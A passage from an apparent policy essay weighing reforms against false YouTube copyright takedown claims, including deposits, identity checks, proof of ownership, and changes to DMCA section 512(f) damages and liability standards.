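The cost of a refundable deposit would fall mainly on false claims. In the automated example, if YouTube caught one false claim in ten and kept the deposit, a deposit of $3 per claim would wipe out the profit. An ordinary webform user, who sends about nine requests in six months, would have to put down $27. Most musicians could afford that, but someone reporting 500 pirated uploads of an album would need $1,500. YouTube would also have to decide which claims were false, and keeping the deposits would give it a financial interest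 in the decision.

Identity checks would have made false claims harder for Minor and probably for Brady, and would give victims someone to sue. They would have done little to stop Media Nov, a registered company that could presumably have passed them. They also discourage honest claimants who have reason to hide their identity, such as a woman trying to remove a private video she filmed herself.

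Requiring proof of ownership would address Shokin's problem more directly. But copyright is automatic, so an independent musician may have no certificate or contract to show. Documents can also mislead. GoPlus had a copyright registration and a signed transfer of rights, but its rival still disputed its ownership. A lighter rule would require every claimant to link to the work or attach a copy, and to show a chain of ownership only if the uploader objects. Attaching a file takes an honest claimant a minute. The rule would have forced Media Nov to choose between a dance track, a choir recording and Koutev's score before YouTube removed anything.

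YouTube could not safely impose all of this by itself. Section 512(c)(3) doesn't require deposits, identity documents or contracts, so a platform that rejected requests without them could lose its safe harbour. Congress would probably have to change the law.

Congress could also add statutory damages to section 512(f). Randazza argued in *Lenz v. Universal* that the section had not effectively protected fair use and called for reform. Fixed damages of $1,000 per false request would have given Shokin a reason to sue over a loss of $8, and a lawyer a reason to take 50 such cases together. But she would still have to prove that Media Nov knew its claim was false, so higher damages alone would mostly punish people like Brady and Minor, whom the law can already reach.

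Lowering the standard to negligence would expose careless companies to liability, but it would also expose a singer who misunderstood fair use and sent one mistaken request. Congress could limit the stricter rule to anyone who sends more than, say, 1,000 requests a year. A company that large can afford to have someone listen to a 50-second video, while a musician who sends three requests a year would keep the protection *Lenz* gives now.
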